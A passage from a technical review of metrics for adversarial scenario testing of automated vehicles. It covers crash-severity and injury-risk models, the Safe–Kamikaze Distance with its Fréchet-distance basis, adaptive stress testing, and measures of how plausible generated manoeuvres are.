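*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the two curves to calculate the probability of at least one injury of a given severity when a car hits an intruder in its lane. It treats the injuries in the two cars as independent once the crash speed is known. With one person in each car, the risk of at least one MAIS 3+ injury in case B is 1 − (1 − 0.0053) × (1 − 0.0022), or 0.75%.

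These curves are unreliable for gentle impacts. The frontal curve gives an 18% chance of injury at a delta-v of zero, and 20% for the bumper tap in the queue. These estimates are high because Wang's sample contains only crashes after which at least one vehicle was towed. The sample also leaves out injuries in cars more than ten years old, and many records have no delta-v. Above 85 km/h, the rear-end curve for minor injuries is inconsistent with the curves for more serious injuries, so Wieberneit and colleagues stop using it there.

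The risk of serious harm also depends on the direction of the impact. Como's dissertation on scoring autonomous vehicles, *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (2022), uses a separate trend line for each direction to estimate the risk of a MAIS 4+ injury or death. At case B's delta-v, the risk is about 1.1% for a side impact, 0.27% for a frontal one and 0.09% for a rear one. The lines are exponentials, and the one for side impacts passes 100% at about 36 mph, so they cannot hold for violent crashes. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) ranks the types of impact in the same order, giving the highest weight to front-to-side collisions and the lowest to rear ones.

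### The same impact speed against a pedestrian

If the tested vehicle, at 1,500 kg, hits a 75 kg pedestrian at case B's impact speed of 9.6 m/s, the momentum formula gives the pedestrian a delta-v of about 9.2 m/s and the car only 0.46 m/s. Judged by the car's delta-v alone, this collision is as mild as the bumper tap.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, estimated the pedestrian's risk from 202 crashes involving people aged 16 or older. According to *IIHS: How vehicle height impacts pedestrian safety*, a trade-press article on the study, the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 15 mph (6.7 m/s), so it must be higher at 9.6 m/s. The driver of the striking car in case B has a risk of 0.5%, so the pedestrian's is at least about nineteen times as high. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different samples and the pedestrian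 sample is small.

The height of the vehicle's front also matters, because it determines where on the body the vehicle hits, as IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* explains. The vehicle's weight matters little, because cars are so much heavier than people. Increasing a car's weight from 1,500 kg to 2,500 kg would raise the pedestrian's delta-v by only 2%.

Como avoids the problem by giving every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist the maximum severity of 1. No such collision can be scored as harmless, but a brush at walking pace scores the same as a fatal impact. Rewarding a search program with this score would therefore not direct it towards the worse collision.

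### The severity classes of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sorts harm into four classes, S0 to S3. Its guidance ties each class to a 10% risk of a given level of injury. The last column gives the delta-v at which Wang's frontal curve reaches that risk.

| Class | Meaning | More than 10% risk of | Delta-v on Wang's frontal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | no injuries | (below the threshold for S1) | none |
| S1 | light to moderate injuries | AIS 1 or higher | already exceeded at zero |
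| S2 | severe injuries, survival probable | AIS 3 or higher | 13 m/s |
| S3 | life-threatening or fatal injuries, survival uncertain | AIS 5 or higher | 19 m/s |

On these curves, case B is S1 for the people in both cars, and the pedestrian collision is at least S2. Other injury models give different classes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in driving software, cites one that puts the threshold for S2 at an impact speed of about 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), which would make case B S2. The paper also makes the conservative assumption that delta-v equals impact speed, while noting that it is about half the impact speed between cars of equal mass. This assumption does not explain the whole difference, because Wang's frontal curve would still give only 2.9% for MAIS 3+ at a delta-v of 9.6 m/s. A report that assigns a class therefore has to name the injury model it used.

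Classes also group together collisions of differing severity, which is a problem for a search program that needs a graded score. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for how safely a vehicle perceives its surroundings, uses a continuous severity score from 0 to 1, based on injury probabilities that a model calculates from relative velocity and impact direction. Collisions with at least a 50% risk of death score from 0.8 to 1, and those likely to damage only bodywork score below 0.4. The 50% threshold is much higher than the 10% that ISO 26262 uses for S3, so a crash with a 40% risk of death is S3 but falls below EPSM's top band.

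### Combining harm with likelihood and avoidability

To produce a single ranking, a test engineer has to combine harm with closeness to collision. Chan's crash index function starts from TTC and also accounts for the severity of the potential collision. A simple function of this kind divides the square of the closing speed, which is proportional to the energy of the impact, by TTC. That gives 100/2.0 = 50 in case A and 100/0.8 = 125 in case B. The result equals twice the product of the closing speed and the required deceleration, so it rises with both the severity of the crash and the braking needed to prevent it.

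Because TTC is in the denominator, the index is zero whenever the motion model predicts no contact, as with the pedestrian at the kerb, however deadly a collision would be. In the study by Gamerdinger and colleagues, the crash index function found only 5% of the critical pedestrians, and 86% of its alarms for pedestrians were false, even though the researchers had used the same function to help label the data. However, the study used the function to decide what a vehicle must perceive, which is not quite what a harm measure is for.

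Tejada and Legius, in *Towards a Quantitative “Safety” Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper for an NHTSA conference, keep the components apart until the last step. They start from the way ISO 26262 decides how rigorously engineers must guard against a hazard. The standard considers the severity of the injuries, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (whether a typical driver could prevent the harm). Koopman and Widen consider controllability a problem for vehicles with no driver. Tejada and Legius replace it with the vehicle's own ability to avoid the collision. Their measure of interaction severity is the risk over the next T seconds:

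R = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) × P(I | H),

where H is the collision, A is a successful avoiding action and I is a severe injury or death.

They illustrate the idea with a cut-in but calculate only P(H). Their method treats the other car's measured position and heading as uncertain, enlarges both cars' outlines for simplicity, and calculates what share of the range of possible positions would make the outlines overlap. Enlarging the outlines makes the method overestimate the probability. The other two terms need outside figures, so the calculation for case B needs some assumed values.

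P(H) is the probability of a collision if the tested vehicle does nothing. The cars meet after 0.8 s unless the adversary speeds up or leaves the lane, so 0.9 is a reasonable guess for P(H). Braking at 7.6 m/s² would prevent the collision only if it began within 0.14 s. With a delay of 0.75 s, and ignoring steering, P(A) is therefore 0. P(I | H) is 0.0053, from Wang's frontal curve for MAIS 3+. The product P(H) × (1 − P(A)) × P(I | H) is 0.0048.

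In case A, braking after the same delay prevents a crash, so only a failure to brake leads to one. Suppose this failure happens one time in twenty.

| | P(H) | 1 − P(A) | P(I given H) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0057 | 0.00026 |
| Case B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |
| Pedestrian, at case B's impact speed | 0.9 | 1 | at least 0.10 | at least 0.09 |

B is about nineteen times as risky as A, and almost all of the difference comes from avoidability. The pedestrian case is about nineteen times as risky as B, entirely because the harm is greater. Readers could not tell from a single score that the two increases have different causes, so a test report should give the factors as well as the product.

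The pedestrian's row also departs from the original definition. Tejada and Legius measure the risk to the tested vehicle's own passengers, who would probably not be injured if it hit a pedestrian. P(I | H) has to cover everyone involved when it is used to judge an adversarial test.

The formula also assumes that H and A are independent. Tejada and Legius call this a first approximation, since a vehicle that is good at avoiding collisions has fewer of them. If P(H) in case A already accounted for braking, it would be 0.045, and multiplying it by 0.05 again would make the risk twenty times too low.

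### Rare deaths among frequent scrapes

When several hazards are present, Tejada and Legius add up their risks. Such totals can hide rare deaths among frequent scrapes. Suppose a death scores 1 and a scrape 0.001. If a software update prevents a thousand scrapes over a test programme but causes one death, the total stays the same. Raising the score for a death only changes how many scrapes equal one death. ISO 26262 permits a similar trade-off, since a hazard that can kill but rarely arises may need less rigorous safeguards than one that often causes light injuries.

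The objection is sound against adding different harms together, which Koopman and Widen criticise on other grounds too, but not against weighing each harm by its probability. The best reply is to keep the weighting and set separate limits for different harms. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* defines its acceptance criterion by injury severity, counting an event only if at least one person suffers an injury of that severity or worse. With a separate limit for deaths, the update fails however many scrapes it prevents.

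Separate limits still depend on the injury-risk curves, because every death in a simulation's results is a calculated probability. On Wang's frontal curve, the driver in the bumper tap has a 0.014% chance of dying. Ten thousand such taps would add 1.4 deaths to the total, more than most of the violent crashes in a test programme would. An engineer has to set the risk of death to zero below some delta-v, or the scrapes will dominate the fatality count as well.

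## The smallest change that turns a safe trajectory into a collision

If the tested vehicle in case A brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.75 s, it avoids the adversary with 4.2 m to spare. The cars would have touched if the adversary had entered the lane 4.2 m further back, or if it had kept the 20 m gap but driven at 18.4 m/s instead of 20. These are the smallest changes in position and speed that turn the manoeuvre into a collision. Unlike TTC, which assumes that the tested vehicle does nothing, they depend on how well it responds.

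Cai Huang and Kurniawati built a safety rating on this idea. They wanted a figure that would let people compare cars, as the star ratings of the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) do, and that developers could recompute after each software update. Their Safe–Kamikaze Distance (SKD) is the mean distance between the adversary's safe trajectories and nearby trajectories that hit the tested vehicle, which they call kamikaze trajectories:

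SKD = (1/N) × Σ d(φ, ψ).

Here φ is a safe trajectory, ψ is a colliding trajectory that a search found close to φ, and the sum runs over all N such pairs. A higher SKD is better for the tested vehicle.

### The distance between two trajectories

The d in the formula is the discrete Fréchet distance. *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance* (Eiter and Mannila, 1994) explains the idea with a man walking a dog. Each follows his own path and may change speed, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the ends of their paths. In the discrete version, each path is a list of points, and the man and the dog move from point to point.

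Suppose a pedestrian walks straight across a road through (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), where the coordinates are metres along and across the road. On another trajectory, they veer towards the car through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3). Pairing the points in order gives gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 2 m. No other pairing has a smaller maximum gap, because (2, 2) is 2 m from the nearest point on the straight path. The Fréchet distance between the trajectories is therefore 2 m.

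A program finds the shortest leash by filling in a table. Its entry c(i, j) is the shortest leash with which the man can reach his point i and the dog its point j:

c(i, j) = max( d(i, j), min( c(i−1, j), c(i, j−1), c(i−1, j−1) ) ),

where d(i, j) is the straight-line distance between the two points. The three terms in the minimum cover a last step by the man alone, by the dog alone and by both. The formula printed in Cai Huang and Kurniawati's paper omits the step by both, which would put a moving pedestrian's trajectory at some distance from itself, but they computed their results with Eiter and Mannila's algorithm, which includes it. The discrete distance can exceed the continuous one by at most the longest step between neighbouring points. For a pedestrian at 2.5 m/s with a point every 0.3 s, that is 0.75 m.

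The freedom to change speed is a problem in traffic because collisions depend on timing. If the pedestrian waits one step at the kerb and then takes the straight path, the man can wait too, so the distance is zero, but the delay may put the pedestrian in front of a car that would otherwise have missed them. The search could produce such a trajectory in Cai Huang and Kurniawati's tests, because the pedestrian there can stand still.

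The end points can cause the opposite error, because the leash must also connect the paths' last points. If the record of a collision stops at the impact, halfway across the road, and the safe crossing continues to the far kerb, the distance is at least the remaining width of the road, even if a tiny change caused the crash. Cai Huang and Kurniawati do not state where their colliding trajectories end. Comparing positions at equal times, up to the moment of impact, would avoid both errors.

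### How the search finds colliding trajectories

The adversary has to hit a car without knowing exactly how it will react. Cai Huang and Kurniawati model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan with incomplete information. The state includes the positions of the adversary and the car, and the parameters of a simplified model of how the car drives. The planning program receives the adversary's state but only a noisy measurement of its distance from the car. It therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

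At every step the program picks the action with the highest expected total reward under its current belief. The reward is large for a collision and includes a penalty that grows with the adversary's distance from the safe trajectory. The simulator then moves both road users, and the program updates its belief from the new measurement. Each run yields one colliding trajectory, which varies slightly between runs because of the noise.

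These may not be the nearest collisions. Ideally every colliding trajectory would lie at the same, smallest distance from its safe one, but Cai Huang and Kurniawati sample within a preset maximum distance. A weak search finds collisions further away, which raises the SKD and makes the vehicle look safer. If the search finds no collision within the maximum, the mean excludes that safe trajectory, even though it may leave the most room for error.

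### A bound on the chance that a small change suffices

Let D be the distance between a safe trajectory and a colliding one drawn at random from the same sources, and let δ be its mean, which SKD estimates. Cai Huang and Kurniawati prove that for any η between 0 and δ,

P(D ≤ η) ≤ (Var(D) + 2ηδ) / (Var(D) + δ²).

The proof uses the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can fall far below its mean. Distances up to η contribute at most η to the mean, so larger ones must contribute at least δ − η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the larger ones contribute at most √(E[D²] × P(D > η)). Combining the two and squaring gives

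P(D > η) ≥ (δ − η)² / E[D²] = (δ − η)² / (Var(D) + δ²).

Subtracting the right-hand side from 1 gives an upper limit on P(D ≤ η), and dropping the −η² term from its numerator gives the theorem. The variance is finite because the test takes place in a bounded area.

For one learned driving program, Cai Huang and Kurniawati report an SKD of 2.31 ± 0.08 from 500 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval. They give no unit, but the distances are presumably in metres. If the pairs are independent, 0.08 = 1.96 × s/√500, so the standard deviation s is 0.91 and the variance 0.83. For a change of half a metre, the bound is

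(0.83 + 2 × 0.5 × 2.31) / (0.83 + 2.31²) ≈ 0.51.

Under the theorem, then, as many as half of all pairs could lie within half a metre of each other. Even as η approaches zero, the bound falls only to 13.5%. Cantelli's inequality, which uses the same mean and variance, gives a bound of Var(D) / (Var(D) + (δ − η)²), or about 20% for half a metre. A tester who has the 500 distances could also count how many are below half a metre.

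A larger sample does not systematically reduce Var(D), which describes how much the distances differ from one another. Cai Huang and Kurniawati are therefore mistaken to argue that it can make Var(D) small enough for the bound to depend only on η and δ. With 50,000 independent pairs instead of 500, the margin of error of the mean would shrink from 0.08 to 0.008, while the variance would stay near 0.83 and the bound near 0.51. Their example of a small enough variance, Var(D) ≤ 2η, already holds here for η = 0.5, and the simplified bound they derive from it is 0.62.

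The mistake matters because SKD was supposed to be sufficient without the variance. Suppose a tenth of the pairs are 0.1 m apart and the rest are 2.56 m apart. The mean is again 2.31 m and the variance is only 0.54 m², even though one pair in ten nearly collides. A low percentile of the distances would reveal these near-collisions, which the mean hides.

The theorem also covers only the trajectories that the search produced. If the search missed nearer collisions, the true chance that a change of size η is enough to cause a collision may be higher than the bound. The theorem does not give the chance that a random small deviation ends in a crash, since most deviations of half a metre may be harmless even when one of them causes a collision.

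### Nine braking controllers and a learned one

Cai Huang and Kurniawati tested SKD with a pedestrian crossing a single-lane road, similar to a Euro NCAP scenario for automatic emergency braking. The car approached at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) and braked at about 3.5 m/s² once the pedestrian was within C times its stopping distance of 9.9 m. Nine versions of the controller used values of C from 0.5 to 1.15, so the most aggressive began braking about 5 m from the pedestrian and the most cautious at 11.4 m. Braking strength varied at random by up to 10%, and speed by up to 5%.

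Five of the safe trajectories were recordings of real pedestrians, and five were synthetic ones that another program had planned in the CARLA simulator. For each controller, the search produced 100 colliding trajectories per safe trajectory, or 500 pairs for each set of five. SKD rose with C in both sets. As a check, the researchers also ran each car 500 times against pedestrians who kept to the safe trajectories, and the collision rate generally fell as SKD rose.

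This is encouraging but easy to achieve, since the nine cars differ only in how early they brake. The most aggressive car hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs on the real trajectories and 80% on the synthetic ones, because these "safe" trajectories had been safe with a different car. For most of its runs, the smallest change that causes a collision is therefore zero. Yet its two SKD values differed by more than 0.5. Cai Huang and Kurniawati attribute the difference to random variation in braking, which the adversary's model of the car left out, and suggest giving the model more uncertainty.

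They then tested the learned program, a controller supplied with CARLA.

| Safe trajectories | SKD | Collisions when the pedestrian keeps to them |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.31 ± 0.08 | 0% |
| Real | 5.70 ± 0.18 | 0% |

SKD might distinguish between two vehicles that both avoid every collision, but here the same software scores two and a half times as high on one set of trajectories as on the other. Part of the gap may come from the car model, which the researchers made smaller to match the real recordings. Two vehicles' scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same safe trajectories, vehicle dimensions, search program and maximum distance.

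The small margins of error are weak evidence of precision, because all 500 pairs in each row start from only five safe trajectories. If differences between those five account for a tenth of the variance in the synthetic set, the margin grows from 0.08 to about 0.26. Adding safe trajectories would reduce this uncertainty much more than adding collisions to the existing ones. It would also be practical, as each simulated run took under 11 seconds and a full assessment 15 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer.

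### Measuring the change in other units

The size of a change can also be measured by the intensity of a particular kind of misbehaviour, instead of by distance along the road. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) does this by replaying a recorded encounter in simulation while making the other road users more distracted, slower to react, more aggressive, more likely to ignore a stop sign, or later in noticing the tested vehicle. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest intensity at which the probability of a collision exceeds a chosen threshold. For distraction, the margin is measured in seconds. These margins capture the timing errors that the Fréchet distance ignores.

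To check the measure, Zanardi and colleagues deliberately impaired a simulated driver. One version received its observations 0.2 s late, and another could not see beyond 10 m. Both generally had smaller margins than the unimpaired driver. Stronger misbehaviour caused more collisions on average, but in some encounters making the disturbance very strong prevented a collision. For instance, a driver who runs a stop sign early enough may clear the junction before the tested vehicle arrives. A search based on the assumption that danger always rises with intensity can therefore miss the smallest dangerous value.

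When an insurer or regulator doesn't have the tested vehicle's software, Zanardi and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the margin by having the vehicle repeat its recorded movements, and an upper limit by giving it the best possible response. If the adversary's speed is varied in case A, the lower limit is close to zero, because the recorded vehicle brakes only to 20 m/s and eventually hits any slower adversary. A vehicle that immediately brakes at 6 m/s² avoids a collision until the adversary is 5.5 m/s slower, and steering or harder braking would raise the upper limit further. The actual margin is 1.6 m/s. These limits are too far apart to tell a good vehicle from a mediocre one.

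The change can also be in the software's input. *When and How Severely* (2026) finds the largest amount of input noise at which a driving model's average path error stays within 15% of its error without noise. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (2024) instead trains an adversary to come close to a collision without causing one. The adversary drives ahead of the tested vehicle on a one-lane road and earns the highest reward for a gap of 0.25 m. Two vehicles that differed in safety had similar crash rates and gaps against adversaries trained this way, so a comparison has to look at how the adversary drove to reach those results.

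A graded distance suits a guided search better than TTC near the boundary between a miss and a crash, because it changes steadily there. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) took a collision from the DeepAccident dataset and shifted the tested vehicle's path sideways by up to 6 m. Around a shift of 2.15 m, a danger score based on TTC dropped from 1 to 0 within 2 cm. The paper's own learned score did not jump, but it varied by only 0.19 over the full range of shifts. The sideways distance to the boundary would have changed steadily over the same range.

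A small change can be enough to cause a collision even when the tested vehicle drives well. *CounterScene* (2026) turns recorded safe scenes into crashes by changing the behaviour of the road user who had kept them safe, and in one scene a slight change of steering produces a head-on collision. Oncoming cars on any two-lane road pass within a couple of metres of each other, so every vehicle there has a small margin by this measure. Drivers rarely make that steering change, so *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports how probable each method's failures are, alongside a severity score based on squared speed.

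## Measures of how plausible a manoeuvre is

The plausibility of a change that causes a collision has to be measured separately from the size of the change. "Plausible" has three meanings in this field, and each needs its own measure. A manoeuvre is physically feasible if a real vehicle could perform it. It is likely if a traffic model gives it a high probability. A set of manoeuvres is realistic if its speeds and accelerations have the same distribution as those in recorded traffic.

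In the cut-in, the adversary can move in the same way in cases A and B, so they are equally feasible. B is less likely because, when the car behind is 10 m/s faster, fewer drivers pull out 8 m ahead of it than 20 m ahead. Realism describes a whole test programme, so it does not apply to either case alone.

### Physical feasibility

The usual measure is the share of time steps at which the adversary's motion exceeds a limit:

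infeasible share = (steps at which |a|, |a_lat| or |j| is above its limit) / (all steps).

Here a is the acceleration along the direction of travel, j is the jerk, and a_lat is the sideways acceleration, which equals the speed times the rate of turn. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives example limits of 7.0 m/s² for a, 6.0 m/s² for a_lat and 0.8 rad/s (46 degrees per second) for the rate of turn. The limit on a_lat is stricter than the limit on the rate of turn above 7.5 m/s, and less strict below that speed.

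A lane change shows what such limits exclude. If a car moves 3.5 m sideways in T seconds and its sideways acceleration follows one cycle of a sine wave, that acceleration peaks at 2π × 3.5 / T² m/s².

| Duration of the lane change | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.9 m/s² | 1.1 m/s³ |
| 2 s | 5.5 m/s² | 17 m/s³ |
| 1 s | 22 m/s² | 138 m/s³ |

The 5-second lane change is ordinary, and the 2-second one is violent but within the limits. The 1-second one needs more than twice the acceleration due to gravity, which no ordinary car's tyres can provide.

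Separate limits on braking and turning can be too loose, because both use the same tyre grip. A car that brakes at 7.0 m/s² while turning at 6.0 m/s² has a total acceleration of √(7.0² + 6.0²) = 9.2 m/s². That requires a dry road and good tyres, and is impossible on a wet road with half the grip. The limits, which *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* calls comfort thresholds, can also be too strict, because a frightened driver on a dry road can brake harder than 7.0 m/s².

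Even the data that a generator learns from may break the limits. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks combined grip, sideways acceleration, jerk and other quantities. In several types of manoeuvre, between 4% and 16% of the training trajectories failed at least one check. A fair standard for a generator is therefore the failure rate of its training data, not zero. The generator met that standard well for most types of manoeuvre, but for one type only 76.6% of its trajectories passed the jerk check, compared with 98.3% in the training data. The paper suggests that this happened because the generator had seen few examples of the manoeuvre and because jerk magnifies small errors in speed.

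The magnification is worse when engineers calculate jerk from positions, because they must take differences three times. At ten positions per second, an error of 1 cm in one position shifts the calculated jerk by 10 to 30 m/s³. Xiao and colleagues put the false jerk from this source at around 20 m/s³ even for smooth motion, which is more than the true jerk of the violent lane change in the table. They therefore fit a smooth curve to seven positions at a time before taking differences. Smoothing also flattens real jolts that last only a few tenths of a second, so the reported share of infeasible steps depends on both the filter and the limits.

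On roundabouts, they subtract the sideways acceleration that the curve itself requires. Without this correction, driving round a curve of 20 m radius at 8 m/s, which takes 3.2 m/s², would break their limit of 3 m/s² although nothing unusual has happened. The correction makes sense for detecting odd driving, but the tyres still have to supply the whole 3.2 m/s², so the corrected figure no longer tests whether the car could hold the road.

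### Likelihood, and the search for the most probable failure

A jump sideways in one second is impossible, but a driver who brakes to a halt on an empty motorway breaks no physical limit. To rate that behaviour, an engineer needs a traffic model that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The likelihood of a trajectory is the product over its steps:

P(trajectory) = p(a₀ | s₀) × p(a₁ | s₁) × … × p(a_t | s_t),

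where s is the state of the traffic and a is the action that the road user takes in it. The result is only as good as the model. The simple driving rules in popular simulators are a poor basis for it, because a rule that always returns the same action gives every other action a probability of zero.

Adaptive stress testing uses likelihood to choose which failure to look for. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the task as an optimisation:

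maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where E is the set of failure states, such as collisions. In words, the search looks for the most probable trajectory that ends in a failure. The search program controls everything random in the simulation, and it learns from a reward that it receives as the run unfolds:

- At each step without a collision, the reward is −M, where M measures how unusual the chosen action is.
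- A collision ends the run with a reward of 0.
- If time runs out without a collision, the reward is −100,000 − 10,000 × (the distance between the car and the pedestrian).

The distance penalty moves early, unsuccessful attempts closer to the car. The printed formula has a sign error that would turn this penalty into a bonus. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations between the action and its average.

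The test has a pedestrian on a crossing and a car that starts 26 to 44 m away at 8 to 14 m/s, with up to 50 steps per run. An earlier version had to train a new search program for every starting position and speed. The 2019 version trains one neural network over the whole range. The network takes only the starting conditions and its own previous action as input, not the internal state of the simulator. A later variant also rewards breaches of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to steer the search towards failures that are the tested vehicle's fault.

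The "most probable" failure may still be very improbable, because the search will accept any collision if it finds no more probable one. A 50-step run that ends in a collision would have to be 2,000 standard deviations from average at every step to receive as large a penalty as a run without a collision. The test report should include the total of M so that readers can judge how probable the failure is.

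M is also not quite a likelihood. If actions follow a bell curve, the logarithm of their probability falls with M², not with M. For example, one pedestrian might make a single movement 4 standard deviations from average, and another might make four movements of 1 standard deviation each, with both otherwise behaving exactly as expected. M adds up to 4 for both, but under the bell curve the four small deviations are about 400 times as probable as the single large one. Because the search adds up M, it penalises sudden, extreme movements less than a true likelihood would.

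### Why raw likelihood favours short manoeuvres

If a traffic model gives each of an adversary's actions a probability of 0.9, the likelihood of the manoeuvre is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005 after 50. The longer manoeuvre looks almost seventy times less plausible, even though its individual steps are just as probable.

The flaw can reverse a ranking. A sudden lunge that takes 10 steps with a probability of 0.8 each has a likelihood of 0.11. This is about twenty times the likelihood of the 50-step manoeuvre, although each step of the lunge is less normal. Maximising raw likelihood therefore favours early attacks by the adversary. The comparison is unfair because the lunge's likelihood leaves out the 40 steps after the crash, while the longer manoeuvre's likelihood includes all 50 steps.

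The simplest correction is to take the average per step, as a geometric mean:

P(trajectory)^(1/n),

where n is the number of steps. Both of the manoeuvres with 0.9 per step then score 0.9, and the lunge scores 0.8. But an average can hide one absurd moment. If 49 steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of one in a million, the mean is 0.75, the same as for a driver whose every action has a probability of 0.75. Reporting the lowest single step next to the mean reveals the difference. The time step must also be the same in any comparison, because a model that predicts every tenth of a second gives different probabilities from one that predicts every half second.

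The reward in adaptive stress testing contains a partial correction. It does not penalise an exactly average action, so a pedestrian who always takes that action can walk for any number of steps without becoming less plausible. But real people vary. In one dimension, a normally distributed action lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, and these distances add up to 8 after 10 steps and 40 after 50.

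A percentile avoids the problem of length and is easier to explain. The engineer calculates the likelihood of many recorded trajectories of the same duration and reports where the adversary's falls among them. Because any exact path is extremely improbable, the engineer can instead measure how often a kind of event occurs. For example, "a cut-in that leaves less than 8 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s" covers many paths, and its frequency per thousand kilometres can be calculated directly from recordings. This frequency is the most useful of these figures for deciding how much a failure matters, but only if the recordings contain enough such events.

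### Comparing generated traffic with recorded traffic

Many papers report neither feasibility nor likelihood for individual manoeuvres. They compare the distribution of speeds or accelerations in all their generated trajectories with the distribution in recordings, often by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of bins, let M now be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

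JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

with both sums over the bins. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2, if they have no bin in common.

Suppose 90% of recorded time steps have gentle acceleration, 9% moderate and 1% hard, while the shares in the generated data are 70%, 20% and 10%. The divergence is 0.038 with natural logarithms and 0.055 with logarithms to base 2. Some software returns the square root, which would be 0.24 for base 2. With only two bins, "gentle" and "everything else", the tenfold rise in hard acceleration would not show. Divergences from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same logarithm base and bins, and either both or neither took the square root.

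The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the values of one distribution to obtain the other, and it needs no bins. If every generated acceleration were 0.5 m/s² too high, the distance would be 0.5 m/s². *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives a scale for judging this distance, which most papers lack. Two halves of the recorded data differed from each other by 0.15 in acceleration on one test platform and 0.10 on the other, so a generator cannot sensibly aim lower. The paper's adversaries were further from the recorded data than the trajectories they started from, at distances of 0.89 and 1.08. The paper's justification is that an attack is not typical driving.

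Similarity to recorded driving is the wrong aim for a test of rare events. *How corner is a corner case?* (2026) describes a generator of motorway traffic that lets an engineer request, for example, the slowest or fastest tenth of possible outcomes. The median speed ranged from 25.2 to 29.8 m/s depending on the request. Generated speeds differed most from recorded speeds at the extremes, as the engineer had requested. Harsh braking made up 0.18% of the samples, compared with 0.12% in the recordings.

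Even removing a defect in the data can cause a large divergence. In 20.44% of the recordings that *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* used, the tested vehicle never moves, so they are poor tests. When the generator had to give the vehicle a destination more than 25 m away, the divergence for initial speed rose from about 0.2 to 1.18 in the paper's scaled units. The scenes were still plausible, because it is normal for a car to be travelling somewhere.

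A low divergence proves even less, because pooling the time steps discards their order. A car that alternates between accelerating and braking at 3 m/s² every tenth of a second has the same distribution of accelerations as one that accelerates at that rate for three seconds and then brakes at it for three, but only the second car's motion is possible. The comparison also ignores the surroundings, so it treats 14 m/s as an ordinary speed even on a pavement.

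### STRIVE's search within a learned prior

STRIVE (Rempe et al., 2022) builds likelihood into the generator. It starts from a neural network called a conditional variational autoencoder, trained on recorded traffic. One part of the network compresses the trajectories in a scene into a short list of numbers, z, and another part turns any z back into trajectories. The network also learns a prior, which gives the probability of each z given the road and the recent past.

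An ordinary adversarial search would alter the positions of the cars directly. STRIVE alters z instead, by following the gradient of an objective that has roughly this form:

minimise (distance from a collision) − λ × log p(z).

The network decodes the result into trajectories at each round. Because the network was trained on real driving, small changes to z tend to produce coordinated changes of speed and direction rather than sudden jumps in a car's position. The weight λ controls the trade-off between keeping the manoeuvre probable and causing a collision.

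STRIVE then ran a second search, with the other road users' trajectories fixed, for a path that would have let the tested vehicle avoid the collision. Scenarios without such a path were of no use for improving the vehicle. This check was important because even a probable manoeuvre may leave no way to avoid a collision, but the check was lenient. The search used the adversary's future trajectory, which no driver knows in advance, and its solution could involve steering as well as braking. This may partly explain why Xiao and colleagues' reference driver, which only brakes, could avoid so few of STRIVE's collisions. STRIVE's adversary also often exceeded Xiao and colleagues' limits, so a learned prior does not guarantee feasible motion either.

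*Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of prior as STRIVE, but sets the weights in the objective with a language model. It reports a "trajectory realism" of 52.3%, against 53.9% for the unmodified generator and 50.0% for one with random disturbances. This score is the sum of five quantities, including the log-likelihood of z, its distance from the original scene and the smoothness of the motion. The five quantities have different units, and some should be high while others should be low. The small drop from 53.9% to 52.3% could therefore mean that the manoeuvres became less likely, less smooth or neither.

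### Two recent generators and their plausibility figures

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes COSTER, a scenario generator that starts with the crash. COSTER takes a recorded scene, picks a moment when the speeds of nearby traffic are hard to predict, and inserts a new car in contact with the tested vehicle. A model trained on ordinary traffic gives the new car a typical position, heading and speed. A second model generates, backwards in time, a path the car could have taken to get there, and COSTER replaces each movement with the nearest one from a set of real movements.

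Kim and Choi compared COSTER with Adv-BMT, an older method that also works backwards but places the crash at random. Swapping parts between the two methods showed them which part affects which measure.

| Placement of the crash | Model of the approach | Adversary leaves the road | Divergence in velocity | Divergence in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned from traffic | COSTER | 10.2% | 0.2485 | 0.0983 |
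| random | COSTER | 51.8% | 0.2451 | 0.1147 |
| learned from traffic | Adv-BMT | 19.4% | 0.2437 | 0.2864 |
| random | Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 0.2394 | 0.3019 |
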